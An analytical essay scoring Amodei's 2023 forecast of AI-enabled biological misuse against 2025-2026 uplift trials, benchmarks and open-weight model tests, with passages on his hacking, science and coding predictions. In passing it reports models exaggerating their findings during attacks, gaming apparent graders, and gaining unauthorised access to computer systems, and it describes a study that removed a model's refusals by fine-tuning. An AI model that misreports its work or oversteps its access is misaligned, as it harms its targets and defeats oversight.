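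Ho and Berg observed in 2025 that models soon reach the top of public benchmarks, and that existing tests do not fully resolve the doubts of the people most sceptical about the danger. Once models beat the experts, a regulator learns little from a still higher score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Hong and colleagues cite on this point, also treats the link between test scores and people's performance in real laboratories as an open question.

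Laboratory trials take so long that the models are out of date when the results appear. Active Site published its findings in February 2026, six months after the last session, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the faster written tests. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is small for the industry, but it occupied a team of four for more than a year. METR therefore considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

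### What the trials of 2026 found about planning

Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights published the largest planning trial in July 2026, the month the forecast window closed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes asking 527 people to write attack plans for four kinds of weapon. Those assigned to biology had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. One group had only the internet, another had an unreleased AI model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which involved the model.

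The researchers decided in advance to call uplift "material" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only radiological weapons met this standard. Biology, with 139 participants, showed the least uplift of the four weapon types. The specialists rated 19% of the model-assisted biological plans as showing instruction at an expert's level or above, compared with 68% for radiological plans. On average, they gave the biological plans a 2.6% chance of leading to mass casualties.

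The biological groups had 45 to 49 people each, about five times as many as in Anthropic's 2025 trial, which makes the result harder to dismiss as chance. The design may have favoured the model, because people who revised their plans had extra time as well as AI help. But a gain in only one of the two kinds of plan would not have met the standard, so "no material uplift" does not rule out some help. Gupta and colleagues tested a single unnamed model and did not compare it with the strongest ones from other companies.

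The Amazon trial found material uplift only for radiological weapons. This is awkward for Anthropic, which had removed them five months earlier, in February 2026, from the threshold that triggers its stronger safeguards. Amazon added protections before releasing its model and reported that the uplift then fell below its limits.

Anthropic's own biological trial for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the first half of 2026, had a different result. The 33 participants were doctoral-level biologists. They averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI models and 0.37 with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. Graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

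This trial is good evidence that AI helps experts to plan, but it does not test the uplift reading, which is about people without doctoral training. It is relevant to the capability reading. If biologists with one of the strongest models of 2026 could not produce a fully viable plan, the model apparently did not supply every missing piece, or not in a form they could use. But a gain of 0.27 among people who already had doctoral training suggests that models now contribute much more than basic textbook knowledge.

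### What the newest models still get wrong

Several studies from 2026 tested models as agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology with programming, leading models matched or exceeded human experts, though an agent could earn partial credit without completing a task. An older OpenAI model also wrote and ran the instructions for a laboratory robot, which successfully assembled DNA. This matters for the argument about tacit skill, because a person with access to such a robot needs less manual skill. But the robot result concerns one procedure on equipment that few beginners have.

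*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND, 2026) examined whether AI agents could use specialised biological software, which normally requires expert knowledge. Many of the seven models tested got about 80% of the questions right when asked which program performs a given function. They did worse when choosing a program for a realistic project, and most could not operate the software consistently. AI developers' safeguards also blocked many requests, which makes some scores hard to interpret.

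OpenAI reported a similarly mixed result for its GPT-5.3 Codex, another 2026 model. It scored 43.8% on a test of laboratory protocols, against 54% for experts. OpenAI's models therefore still trailed experts on at least one written test in the year the forecast window closed.

The most demanding of these tests is probably *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026), in which models design complete experiments for copying and joining pieces of DNA. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall. It wrote a correct protocol in 27% of its attempts and failed all ten attempts at 14 of the 50 protocol tasks. Its failed plans usually looked complete and confident, and only someone who already knew what the experiment required would notice the mistakes.

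This is consistent with Rodriguez and colleagues' finding that 2026 models had stopped making several particular mistakes, but it limits what can be concluded from that finding. A model can choose the right parts for one fairly simple design and still fail to put together a more complicated one. Solving 36 of the 50 tasks in ten attempts is impressive, but a beginner with ten confidently worded plans would have to find the one that works, perhaps by trying each in the laboratory.

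By October 2026, three months after the window closed, models could supply far more of the missing pieces than in 2023, but they were still unreliable on complex designs. On this evidence, the capability reading was close to coming true by July 2026 for individual questions and short tasks, but not for a whole project. The uplift reading is harder to score at that date because the large laboratory trial used models about a year older than those available then. It had come true for written problems by 2025, when models more than tripled beginners' accuracy, but the best available evidence for laboratory work was still negative.

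### What Amodei wrote in June 2026

In June, about a month before the window closed, Amodei returned to the subject in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI poses "very real risks to cybersecurity", and added, "I believe that biological risks may soon follow". He referred readers to his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, for a fuller discussion of biological dangers.

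In July 2023 Amodei told the senators that biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". Almost three years later he still placed them in the future, and he used the weaker word "may". Taken literally, his later sentence suggests he did not think the prediction had clearly come true. If "soon" means one to two years, the new date is between mid-2027 and mid-2028, one to two years after his original window ended.

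Amodei's defenders can reply that he was applying a higher standard in 2026 than in 2023. His 2026 example was a model that had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved its importance "beyond doubt", and nothing comparable had happened in biology. In 2023 he warned only of a substantial risk that models would have the necessary knowledge, so he could consistently believe that some danger already existed and that a more obvious one was coming. Later in the same essay he wrote, about AI in general, that "now the risks are clearly here", and he included biological weapons among the four dangers for which he wanted compulsory testing.

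This defence makes the two statements compatible, but it also shows that "biological risks" can mean very different things. The risks arrived in May 2025 if the term means a danger that a company cannot rule out, but they had not arrived by June 2026 if it means a demonstrated ability that changes the security of whole countries, as in Amodei's example from cybersecurity. In the essay, Amodei did not mention the date he gave in 2023 or say which standard he had meant then.

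He had no obvious reason to understate the danger. In the essay he argues for giving the government power to block the release of dangerous models, and Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside it. His strongest argument would have been that AI could already guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. He also believed that severe biological risks might be much harder to manage than cyberattacks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. He still wrote "may soon follow", which is fairly good evidence that Anthropic had no clear proof of such a capability in the last weeks of the forecast window.

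## What becomes of the prediction with safeguards, and without them?

Amodei's forecast was about a world without appropriate guardrails, and from May 2025 the leading American companies were adding them. A strict scorer could therefore call the forecast void. But a developer can still switch off the safeguards and let testers measure what the model can do, and researchers can study models already available without effective safeguards, especially open-weight models.

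### Frontier models with the safeguards off

In April 2026 SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The model scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than every specialist who had taken it. Only one earlier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also scored higher than all of them.

Developers also train the model itself to refuse, so switching off the filters does not remove every safeguard. On SecureBio's test about dangerous pathogens, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. Counting refusals as wrong answers understates what a model knows, while counting only the questions it answered may overstate it, since those may be easier. GPT-5.5 refused almost none of the questions on that test or the virology test, so its scores on them are probably close to its real ability.

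For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied a version of its November 2026 model without filters or trained refusals. SecureBio found it highly capable but saw no "distinct step change in biological capabilities" compared with earlier models. The test also showed how easily a developer can change refusals. An early version with only the filters removed rarely refused one set of hazardous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied another version that refused them all.

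*BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models can tell dangerous biological questions from harmless ones, also summarises why Claude Opus 4.8 has safeguards. Anthropic released that model before the forecast window closed. There was evidence that it could "plausibly" help people with basic technical backgrounds towards known biological weapons, but the model did not cross the next threshold, which concerns experts and new weapons. That evidence goes a little further than Anthropic's 2025 statement that it could not rule out the danger, but it does not establish that the model gives such help.

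Tests like these are the best evidence for the capability reading, because they use the strongest models. They show less about the practical danger, since an attacker would have to steal a version without safeguards or defeat the safeguards on the public one. Tests of open-weight models show more about the practical danger because anyone can download those models, but they are weaker evidence for the capability reading because the models are somewhat less capable.

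### What Amodei said about released models

Amodei told the senators that smaller open models had benefits that might outweigh their risks, and that even the largest ones released by July 2023 posed "relatively limited" risks. But he objected to where the trend toward larger open models was leading, because a released model is "entirely out of your hands" (Senate Judiciary Committee transcript). He wanted Congress to challenge advocates of open release to find guardrails that were harder to remove.

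The next day Anthropic made a more specific prediction. It suspected that, without new kinds of mitigation, malicious people could adapt openly available models to obtain harmful biological abilities if "sufficiently capable base models" were released.

Amodei's forecast of two to three years was for frontier models, and open-weight models reach the same level later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts them consistently 6 to 12 months behind, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gap at less than a year. Adding 6 to 12 months to the forecast window means open-weight models should become dangerous between January 2026 and July 2027. These models are the natural test of the forecast, and that period has not ended yet.

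### How capable were open-weight models by July 2026?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests leading models, including Chinese ones. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April, was about eight months behind the frontier. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it on 16 June. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December 2025.

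Another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, appeared in July and may have narrowed the gap. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that it was about six months behind, and at least four, and thought its test scores probably overstated its ability. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that K3 came close to Claude Opus 4.6 on most of the company's tests of ordinary biological work. But the model kept reasoning about how a "grader" would mark it, even when there was no grader, which is another reason to discount its scores. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, two days after the forecast window closed, so GLM-5.2 is the safer model to use in scoring the prediction.

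GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 on CAISI's overall measure, which covers software, mathematics and general science but not dangerous biology. GPT-5.2 came out five months after OpenAI first activated its High safeguards. If GLM-5.2 also matched it in biology, then before the window closed anyone could download a model more capable than the ones that had led Anthropic and OpenAI to add protections in 2025. CAISI's results make this likely but do not establish it. On one set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, about the same as Opus 4.8. On a harder set, it scored 74.5%, against 79.5% for Opus 4.8 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview.

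CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and measured whether it would answer and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered far more than the American models did, though fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI treats such figures as a minimum for open-weight models, because people who run a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

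Government testers have published much more about hacking than about biology. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, and CAISI's evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, covered scientific knowledge but not biological misuse. Governments have good reason to keep biological results private, but this leaves the public with only indirect evidence about the potential for biological misuse of the strongest open-weight models of 2026.

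### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since 2019, on 5 August 2025, eleven days into the forecast window. Before the release, it ran the most thorough public test of an open-weight model's biological abilities. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of over a million dollars, and trained private versions of the model to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology.

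The refusals almost disappeared, and the model lost little or no general ability. This supports Amodei's view that a released model's guardrails offer little protection against a determined person. The extra biological training achieved less. The altered model did slightly better than o3, OpenAI's leading model that spring, on one of the company's four internal tests and worse on the other three. It was still far below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average.

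According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High capability. On most of the biological tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not given these other models the same hostile training, so the comparison underestimated how capable an attacker could make them.

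OpenAI judged gpt-oss itself, and the margin was thin. Only 19 days earlier it had treated ChatGPT agent as High capability, although SecureBio had found it about as capable as o3 on most tasks. One would expect a company to be more cautious about a release it can never take back. OpenAI's best defence is that ChatGPT agent was clearly better at combining many sources, the skill that most worried the testers, and that comparable open-weight models were already public, so holding back gpt-oss would have protected few people.

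This is evidence that open-weight models lacked some of the missing pieces when the forecast's window opened, but it doesn't show what they lacked a year later. By then the best open-weight models had roughly caught up with the frontier models of late 2025. Even the stronger models of 2026 made serious mistakes in complex experimental designs, so open-weight models very probably did too.

### Can developers leave the knowledge out?

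If refusals are easy to remove, a developer might instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the training data of gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced this way. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but the two were about equal.

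This is a weak test of the idea, because a model can still learn a fact that appears in half as many documents. Removing a subject completely might work better, but would make the model less useful to biologists. The result is also reassuring, because if halving the biology data did so little harm, an attacker may not gain much by putting the data back.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines models that learn from biological data instead of ordinary text. It reports that further training could quickly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases. Chatbots may behave differently, but neither study justifies releasing a dangerous model with filtered data as the only safeguard.

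By June 2026, the condition in Amodei's forecast was nearly met. A strong model was freely available, it answered many sensitive biological questions, and its maker could not stop anyone from removing its safeguards. The forecast can therefore still be scored, even if the safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI worked perfectly.

It is less clear how much such a model adds to what an attacker could find anyway. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still listed this as an open question in September 2026. Researchers call the addition "marginal risk", and developers often defend an open release by pointing out that similar models are already public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up. If each of ten releases raised the danger by 10% over what was already available, no single release would look alarming, but together they would multiply the danger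 by about 2.6.

### Has AI helped anyone attempt a biological attack?

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a biological attack, or a serious attempt at one, that AI materially helped. In October 2026 the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* offered nine predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack might happen, which implies that none had happened yet.

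There has been at least one alleged biological plot. IBTimes UK's *Doctor Charged in ISIS-Linked 'Bio-Terror' Plot To Carry Out Mass Poisoning* (2026) reports that Indian investigators charged a doctor and two other men in September over a plan to poison people with ricin, a plant toxin. The courts were still weighing the evidence, and the outlet's summary of the charges does not mention AI.

Terrorists do use chatbots for other purposes. In *Tell me how to make a bomb*, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research organisation, counted at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America between the start of 2025 and October 2026. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the group behind the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025 had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making. This doesn't establish that ChatGPT materially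 helped the group, because people could learn to make bombs long before chatbots existed. Investigators would have the same difficulty with a biological case, because they would need to work out what the attackers could have done without AI.

These cases are better evidence of what terrorists want than of what models can do. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, argues that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If most violent people would choose a bomb anyway, years could pass without anyone using a model to build a biological weapon, even if the model were able to help.

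### Why have there been so few attacks?

The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year. Yet the country's deadliest modern biological attack is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Almost none of the many people who have had much of the relevant knowledge have used it to kill.

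One explanation is that the people who could make such a weapon are rarely the people who want one. *Dark Speculation* (2025) takes this argument from the writer Holden Karnofsky, who fears that AI will give the necessary skills to people who want the weapon. If he is right, the good behaviour of biologists is not reassuring, because the danger comes from people who don't yet have their skills.

The history of al-Qaeda counts partly against this explanation. Harmouch (2026) finds that the group has been interested in weapons of mass destruction for nearly three decades and has reaffirmed that interest in recent publications. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, notes that terrorists are often well educated but have only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality since 11 September 2001. Intent and a good general education were evidently not enough. The historical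 record is consistent with either a lack of specialist knowledge, which AI could supply, or practical obstacles that AI does little to change.

### How much do quiet years prove?

Suppose 100 people want to carry out a biological attack, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance in any year of getting as far as a serious attempt. The chance of at least one attempt is then about 1% a year. If dangerous models tripled each person's chance, the yearly chance of at least one attempt would be about 3%. Suppose also that an observer starts with even odds that the models are dangerous. The table shows how much years without an attempt should lower that estimate, for a tripling and for two larger increases.

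| Yearly chance of an attempt if models are dangerous (1% if they are not) | Estimate after one quiet year | After two | Quiet years needed to bring it down to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 49.5% | 49.0% | 54 |
| 10% | 47.6% | 45.2% | 12 |
| 50% | 33.6% | 20.3% | 2 |

Years without attempts are therefore good evidence against the prediction that dangerous models would lead to frequent attempts, but almost none against a moderate increase in a very rare event.

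The evidence is weaker still because some attempts never become public, either because the people involved give up or fail or because the police keep the case secret. If the public hears of only half of all attempts, two quiet years lower the estimate in the middle row to 47.7% instead of 45.2%. Safeguards may also have prevented some attempts. If they prevent 90% of the additional attempts, the yearly chance in that row falls from 10% to 1.9%, and two quiet years leave the estimate at 49.5%.

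The second complication matters less as open-weight models improve, because a developer cannot enforce its filters on a model that runs on someone else's computer. But there has been little time to observe the effect. Anthropic assumed in its policy that an attacker might spend up to a year on a project, so someone who began with GLM-5.2 in June 2026 could still be working on it that December.

### The sceptic's reply

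A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still object that if years without attacks don't count against the danger, a company can't cite them as evidence that its safeguards worked. If no attacks occur, anyone who believes in the danger needs other evidence for it.

Bergen recalls that the United States went to war with Iraq in 2003 because of false claims by defectors and policymakers' faulty assumptions about Saddam Hussein's arsenal. He still takes the biological danger from AI seriously, partly because industry leaders, not politicians, are raising the alarm. That is a poor reason to believe this forecast, since one of those leaders made it.

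People who believe in the danger can reply that waiting for an attack is a bad way to learn about a risk this large, and that past experience is a poor guide to a new technology. Both points are sound, but they are reasons to look for other evidence rather than do without it. The most useful evidence would be a laboratory trial in which novices carry out harmless tasks with one of the open-weight models of 2026, which researchers could run without any AI company's permission. If those novices did no better than people with only the internet, the sceptic would have a stronger argument than decades without an attack could provide.

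## What other dates did Anthropic's leaders give, and how did they turn out?

In his written testimony in the summer of 2023, Amodei was concerned that within two to three years people could misuse AI "on a grand scale" in cybersecurity, nuclear technology and chemistry, as well as biology. He expected AI to contribute to major scientific advances in the same period. He later gave dates for Anthropic's safety levels, for AI that writes software and for models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners. Several of these forecasts are easier to score than the biological one, because people can check whether a program runs or a proof is correct.

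### Hacking

Amodei gave hacking far less attention than biology. He listed hacking as one of several items in his written statement and left it out of the opening remarks he read aloud, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. On the next page of the statement, he weakened the claim, saying that Anthropic only suspected that "similar misuse may be possible" in the cyber, chemical and nuclear domains. The company had studied biology for six months, and he described no comparable work on the other domains.

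Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, posted fifteen months later in October 2024, described the warning differently. It said that "about a year ago" the company had warned of "real risks in the cyber and CBRN domains within 2-3 years". This gave hacking the same weight as biology, which the testimony had not done. It also made the deadline less clear, because the two to three years ended in July 2026 if counted from July 2023, but in October 2026 if counted from October 2023.

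By then the company had better grounds for worrying about hacking. Claude 2 had solved 2% of a standard set of real programming problems in October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% a year later. Anthropic's testers had found that models could already help with a broad range of hacking tasks. The company expected the next generation to be more effective because it would be able to plan over many steps.

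The first strong evidence of misuse came early in the forecast window. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025), Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described a group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Claude also made up some login details and exaggerated some of its findings, so the attackers could not rely on its output without checking it.

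Claude Mythos Preview followed in the first half of 2026. In June, Amodei called it perhaps the "most emblematic" evidence of AI's power and wrote that such models could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. He did not claim that they had already done so.

The hacking forecast therefore came true on time as a claim about what AI can do. Unlike in biology, attackers also got substantial help from AI in real attacks, even though Anthropic's safeguards were switched on. The forecast's phrase "on a grand scale" is harder to defend. A campaign that breaks into a few of its 30 targets is serious, but human hackers have done much worse. It is also unclear how far AI has widened what the testimony called "the set of people who can wreak havoc". The state-sponsored group presumably had skilled hackers already and used AI mainly to save labour. The extortion case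 fits the forecast better, because one person did what would normally take a team.

### Chemical and nuclear weapons

Much less evidence supports the forecasts about chemistry and nuclear technology. In the 2026 Amazon trial, the models' help with chemical and nuclear weapons did not meet the standard for material uplift, though stronger models might give more. Their help with radiological weapons did meet it, but those weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

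The two forecasts have fared differently since 2023. OpenAI has treated models as High capability in biology and chemistry since July 2025, and Anthropic's lower threshold still covers chemical weapons. The companies therefore could not rule out the chemical danger, which counts as a hit only under the precaution reading. Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its thresholds in February 2026. In 2023 Amodei wanted safety tests to give top priority to misuse of "biology, cybersystems, or radiological materials". In June 2026 he proposed compulsory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and AI that automates AI research, but not for chemical or radiological weapons.

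Nuclear technology was an odd item on the list because the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material, and a chatbot does not change that. Amodei offered no evidence for this part of the forecast, and none has appeared since.

### Scientific discovery

In the same testimony, Amodei wrote that in two to three years AI systems "may facilitate extraordinary insights" in many fields of science and engineering, and that this "will cause a revolution in technology and scientific discovery". He hedged the first claim but not the second. The deadline was 25 July 2026.

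The most striking results came after the window closed, the first of them by three days. On 28 July Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. The work took 60 hours, so the model very probably had the necessary ability before the window closed. The larger mathematical results came in the autumn. In October both OpenAI and Anthropic released refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that on 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

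These are clearly extraordinary insights. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came just under 40 months after the hearing, about 11% over the 36-month limit. That is very good for a forecast made when chatbots were still bad at school mathematics.

Amodei was less accurate about the range of fields that would advance. He had predicted advances across many sciences and in engineering, but these results are in mathematics, theoretical computer science and cryptography, which are closely related and need no laboratory. In June 2026 he was still describing advances in medicine as yet to come. He expected AI to greatly increase the number of new drugs that regulators have to assess, and wrote that if his predictions were correct there would "soon" be many treatments that work well "out of the blue".

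Events also came in a different order than Amodei had expected. Shortly after the hearing, he discussed scientific discovery with Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. He thought biology suited models especially well because a biologist needs to know many facts and connect them, whereas a physicist needs to "think and come up with a formula". He said models already had the facts and were "just on the cusp" of being able to connect them. In mathematics, they were only beginning to prove fairly simple theorems and made "really dumb mistakes". Three years later, models were settling famous mathematical problems, but no similarly famous biological discovery had appeared.

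### Why did hacking and mathematics come before biology?

Part of the explanation is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the result automatically. A computer can often check a proof or test a piece of software within seconds, but a biological experiment can take days or weeks, and somebody has to do it by hand.

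Amodei made a similar distinction in early 2026, when he spoke to Patel again in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that mathematics and programming offer "objective rewards", and that he was very confident about tasks with verifiable results. He still had a little doubt about other tasks, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing method.

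Quick checking helps the user as well as the developer. If a model's suggestion works one time in 100 and a computer can test every suggestion automatically, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one that works. A beginner in a laboratory with time and materials for only five attempts has a 5% chance. In 2023 Amodei thought that models' unreliability was what kept people safe from biological misuse, but it offers much less protection against hacking.

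A hacker also needs no dangerous materials and no skill with laboratory equipment. Once a model can operate a computer, it can carry out the attack itself. In biology, a person still has to act on the model's advice, and beginners in Active Site's laboratory trial often failed at that step.

Finally, hacking is easier to observe than work on biological weapons. Criminals attack computers every day, so a change in their methods soon becomes visible, while serious attempts at biological attacks are so rare that years without one are weak evidence of safety. An AI company can also watch an attack that runs through its own service, but it can't see what someone does in a laboratory. Some of the difference between the two forecasts may therefore reflect how much evidence is available rather than how great the danger is.

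Even so, the hacking prediction was much more clearly correct. It was also easier to make, because criminals adopt most new technology sooner or later. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that the first misuse of any invention is "just petty scams". A sceptic in 2023 could have given a 90% chance that hackers would make serious use of AI within three years and still have thought the biological warning far-fetched. Someone who said 90% would have earned a better Brier score than someone who said 50% (0.01 against 0.25). Amodei gave no separate probability for hacking, so we can't tell whether he thought it more likely than the biological threat.

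He also admitted to Patel that he might not have predicted "the specific direction of code", meaning how far programming would run ahead of other skills. Models did become dangerous as hackers, as he had predicted, mainly because they became so good at programming.

Whether biology will follow depends on how well skills carry over from one kind of task to another. Amodei told Patel that he already saw "substantial generalization" from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't. If he is right, the biological risks are arriving a year or two later than predicted, and his June 2026 remark that they "may soon follow" is reasonable. If skills carry over poorly, models could keep improving at hacking and mathematics for years while giving beginners in a laboratory little help.

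### Conversation and programming

Patel also asked Amodei in 2023 when AI would reach something like human level. Amodei said it depended on the standard. He thought a model that seemed "like a generally well educated human", even after an hour's conversation, could arrive in two or three years, that is, between August 2025 and August 2026. He said the models of 2023 seemed like interns in most areas and "savants" in a few.

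This forecast came true, probably early. In its October 2024 post, Anthropic reported that the best model score on a set of very hard science questions had risen from 38.8% in November 2023 to 77.3% in September 2024. Human experts scored 81.2%, and no ordinary educated person could come close to the models' score. These questions didn't test conversation, and models at that time still made elementary mistakes that a person would not. But by early 2026 Amodei described models as progressing from the level of a clever school pupil to that of a clever university student, and then to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work, with programming further ahead.

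The standard was modest, as he said at the time. He did not expect such a model to be able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. Those things might happen later, though he suspected all the important thresholds would come "within a few years".

Amodei was much bolder about programming. At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, he said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ..." (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). The first deadline fell between June and September 2025 and the second in March 2026.

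Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that the 90% forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers, but he did not say when. He had not limited the forecast to particular companies when he made it in March 2025. He also placed the forecast "eight or nine months ago", which makes the deadline look later than it was, because the event at the Council had been about eleven months earlier. In his June 2026 essay he wrote only that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies", so the forecast of "essentially all" had failed even for the most enthusiastic users.

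He complained to Patel that people thought he meant companies would need 90% fewer programmers, whereas the share of lines that AI writes is "a very weak criterion". A model might write every line while a person still decides what to build, tests it and sets up the systems it runs on. The complaint is fair, because he had said at the Council that programmers would still have to do such things. But a forecast can be nearly right in its literal terms and still mislead listeners about the consequences. The capability and uplift readings of the biological warning differ in the same way.

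### Models that act on their own

At the hearing, Amodei said the risks from "truly autonomous models" were further away than the biological ones, but perhaps not "a whole lot more" than two to three years away, and he repeated this to Senator Hawley. He told Patel that he did not expect models to be autonomous enough within two years to cause such trouble, but that "it might not be very far behind that at all".

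None of these remarks contains a date. If "not a whole lot more" means up to two extra years, the risks were due between July 2026 and July 2028, so the forecast is still open. The early evidence favours it. Reports emerged in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, a small-scale example of what people who worry about autonomous AI have in mind.

Amodei's predicted order of events looks doubtful, however. He expected biological misuse first and autonomous models afterwards. By the end of 2026 there were documented cases of models breaking into systems without permission, but apparently none of a model materially helping with a biological attack.

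In June 2026, shortly before those reports, Amodei wrote that serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind" the biological ones. He had used almost the same words to Patel three years earlier. He did not explain whether the danger was still about as far off as before or whether he now meant something more serious. Because he could repeat the forecast almost unchanged after three years, it is nearly impossible to score.

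AI that speeds up AI research is a related danger because it could make all the others arrive sooner. In a securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The decision resembles the 2025 safeguard activations, when companies acted before they had proof. The filing is consistent with Amodei's remark that the important thresholds would all come within a few years, but it does not show that AI had taken over most of the research.

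### Dates for the safety levels

After Anthropic defined its safety levels, interviewers began asking when models would reach them. In *Dario Amodei Anthropic CEO on Claude AGI the Future of AI Humanity* (2024), a copy of the November 2024 Fridman interview, Amodei said he would not be surprised if ASL-3 came in 2025. He thought 2024 was still possible and would have been very surprised if it took until 2030. At the Council in March 2025, he said, "We may actually hit that this year."

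Anthropic activated ASL-3 ten weeks after the event at the Council, so both forecasts were right about safeguards. The second forecast deserves little credit because Amodei runs the company that decides whether to activate ASL-3, and the company had signalled the change in February.

The predictions are in doubt as claims about AI's abilities. Amodei told the Council that an ASL-3 model could let an unskilled person, "simply by talking to the model and following its instructions", do things that now require something like a doctorate in virology. Without safeguards, he said, the number of people able to do highly destructive things would grow a thousandfold, from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions. That is far more concrete than his 2023 phrase, "greatly widen the range of actors". His claim about unskilled people also goes well beyond Anthropic's written threshold, which assumes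 a basic technical background.

No published research shows anything close to an increase from tens of thousands of people to tens of millions. The Active Site trial, which began a month after the activation, falls furthest short. Later models may have helped more, but an increase that large would happen only if at least a large share of the beginners who tried were successful.

Amodei also gave a date range for the next level, ASL-4, in an April 2024 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, summarised in This Week Health's *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able*. He said that between 2025 and 2028 AI might greatly strengthen states' military abilities, and that models might become able to copy themselves and survive without human help. The headline gave only the earliest year of his range, as some newspapers had done with "two to three years" in 2023.

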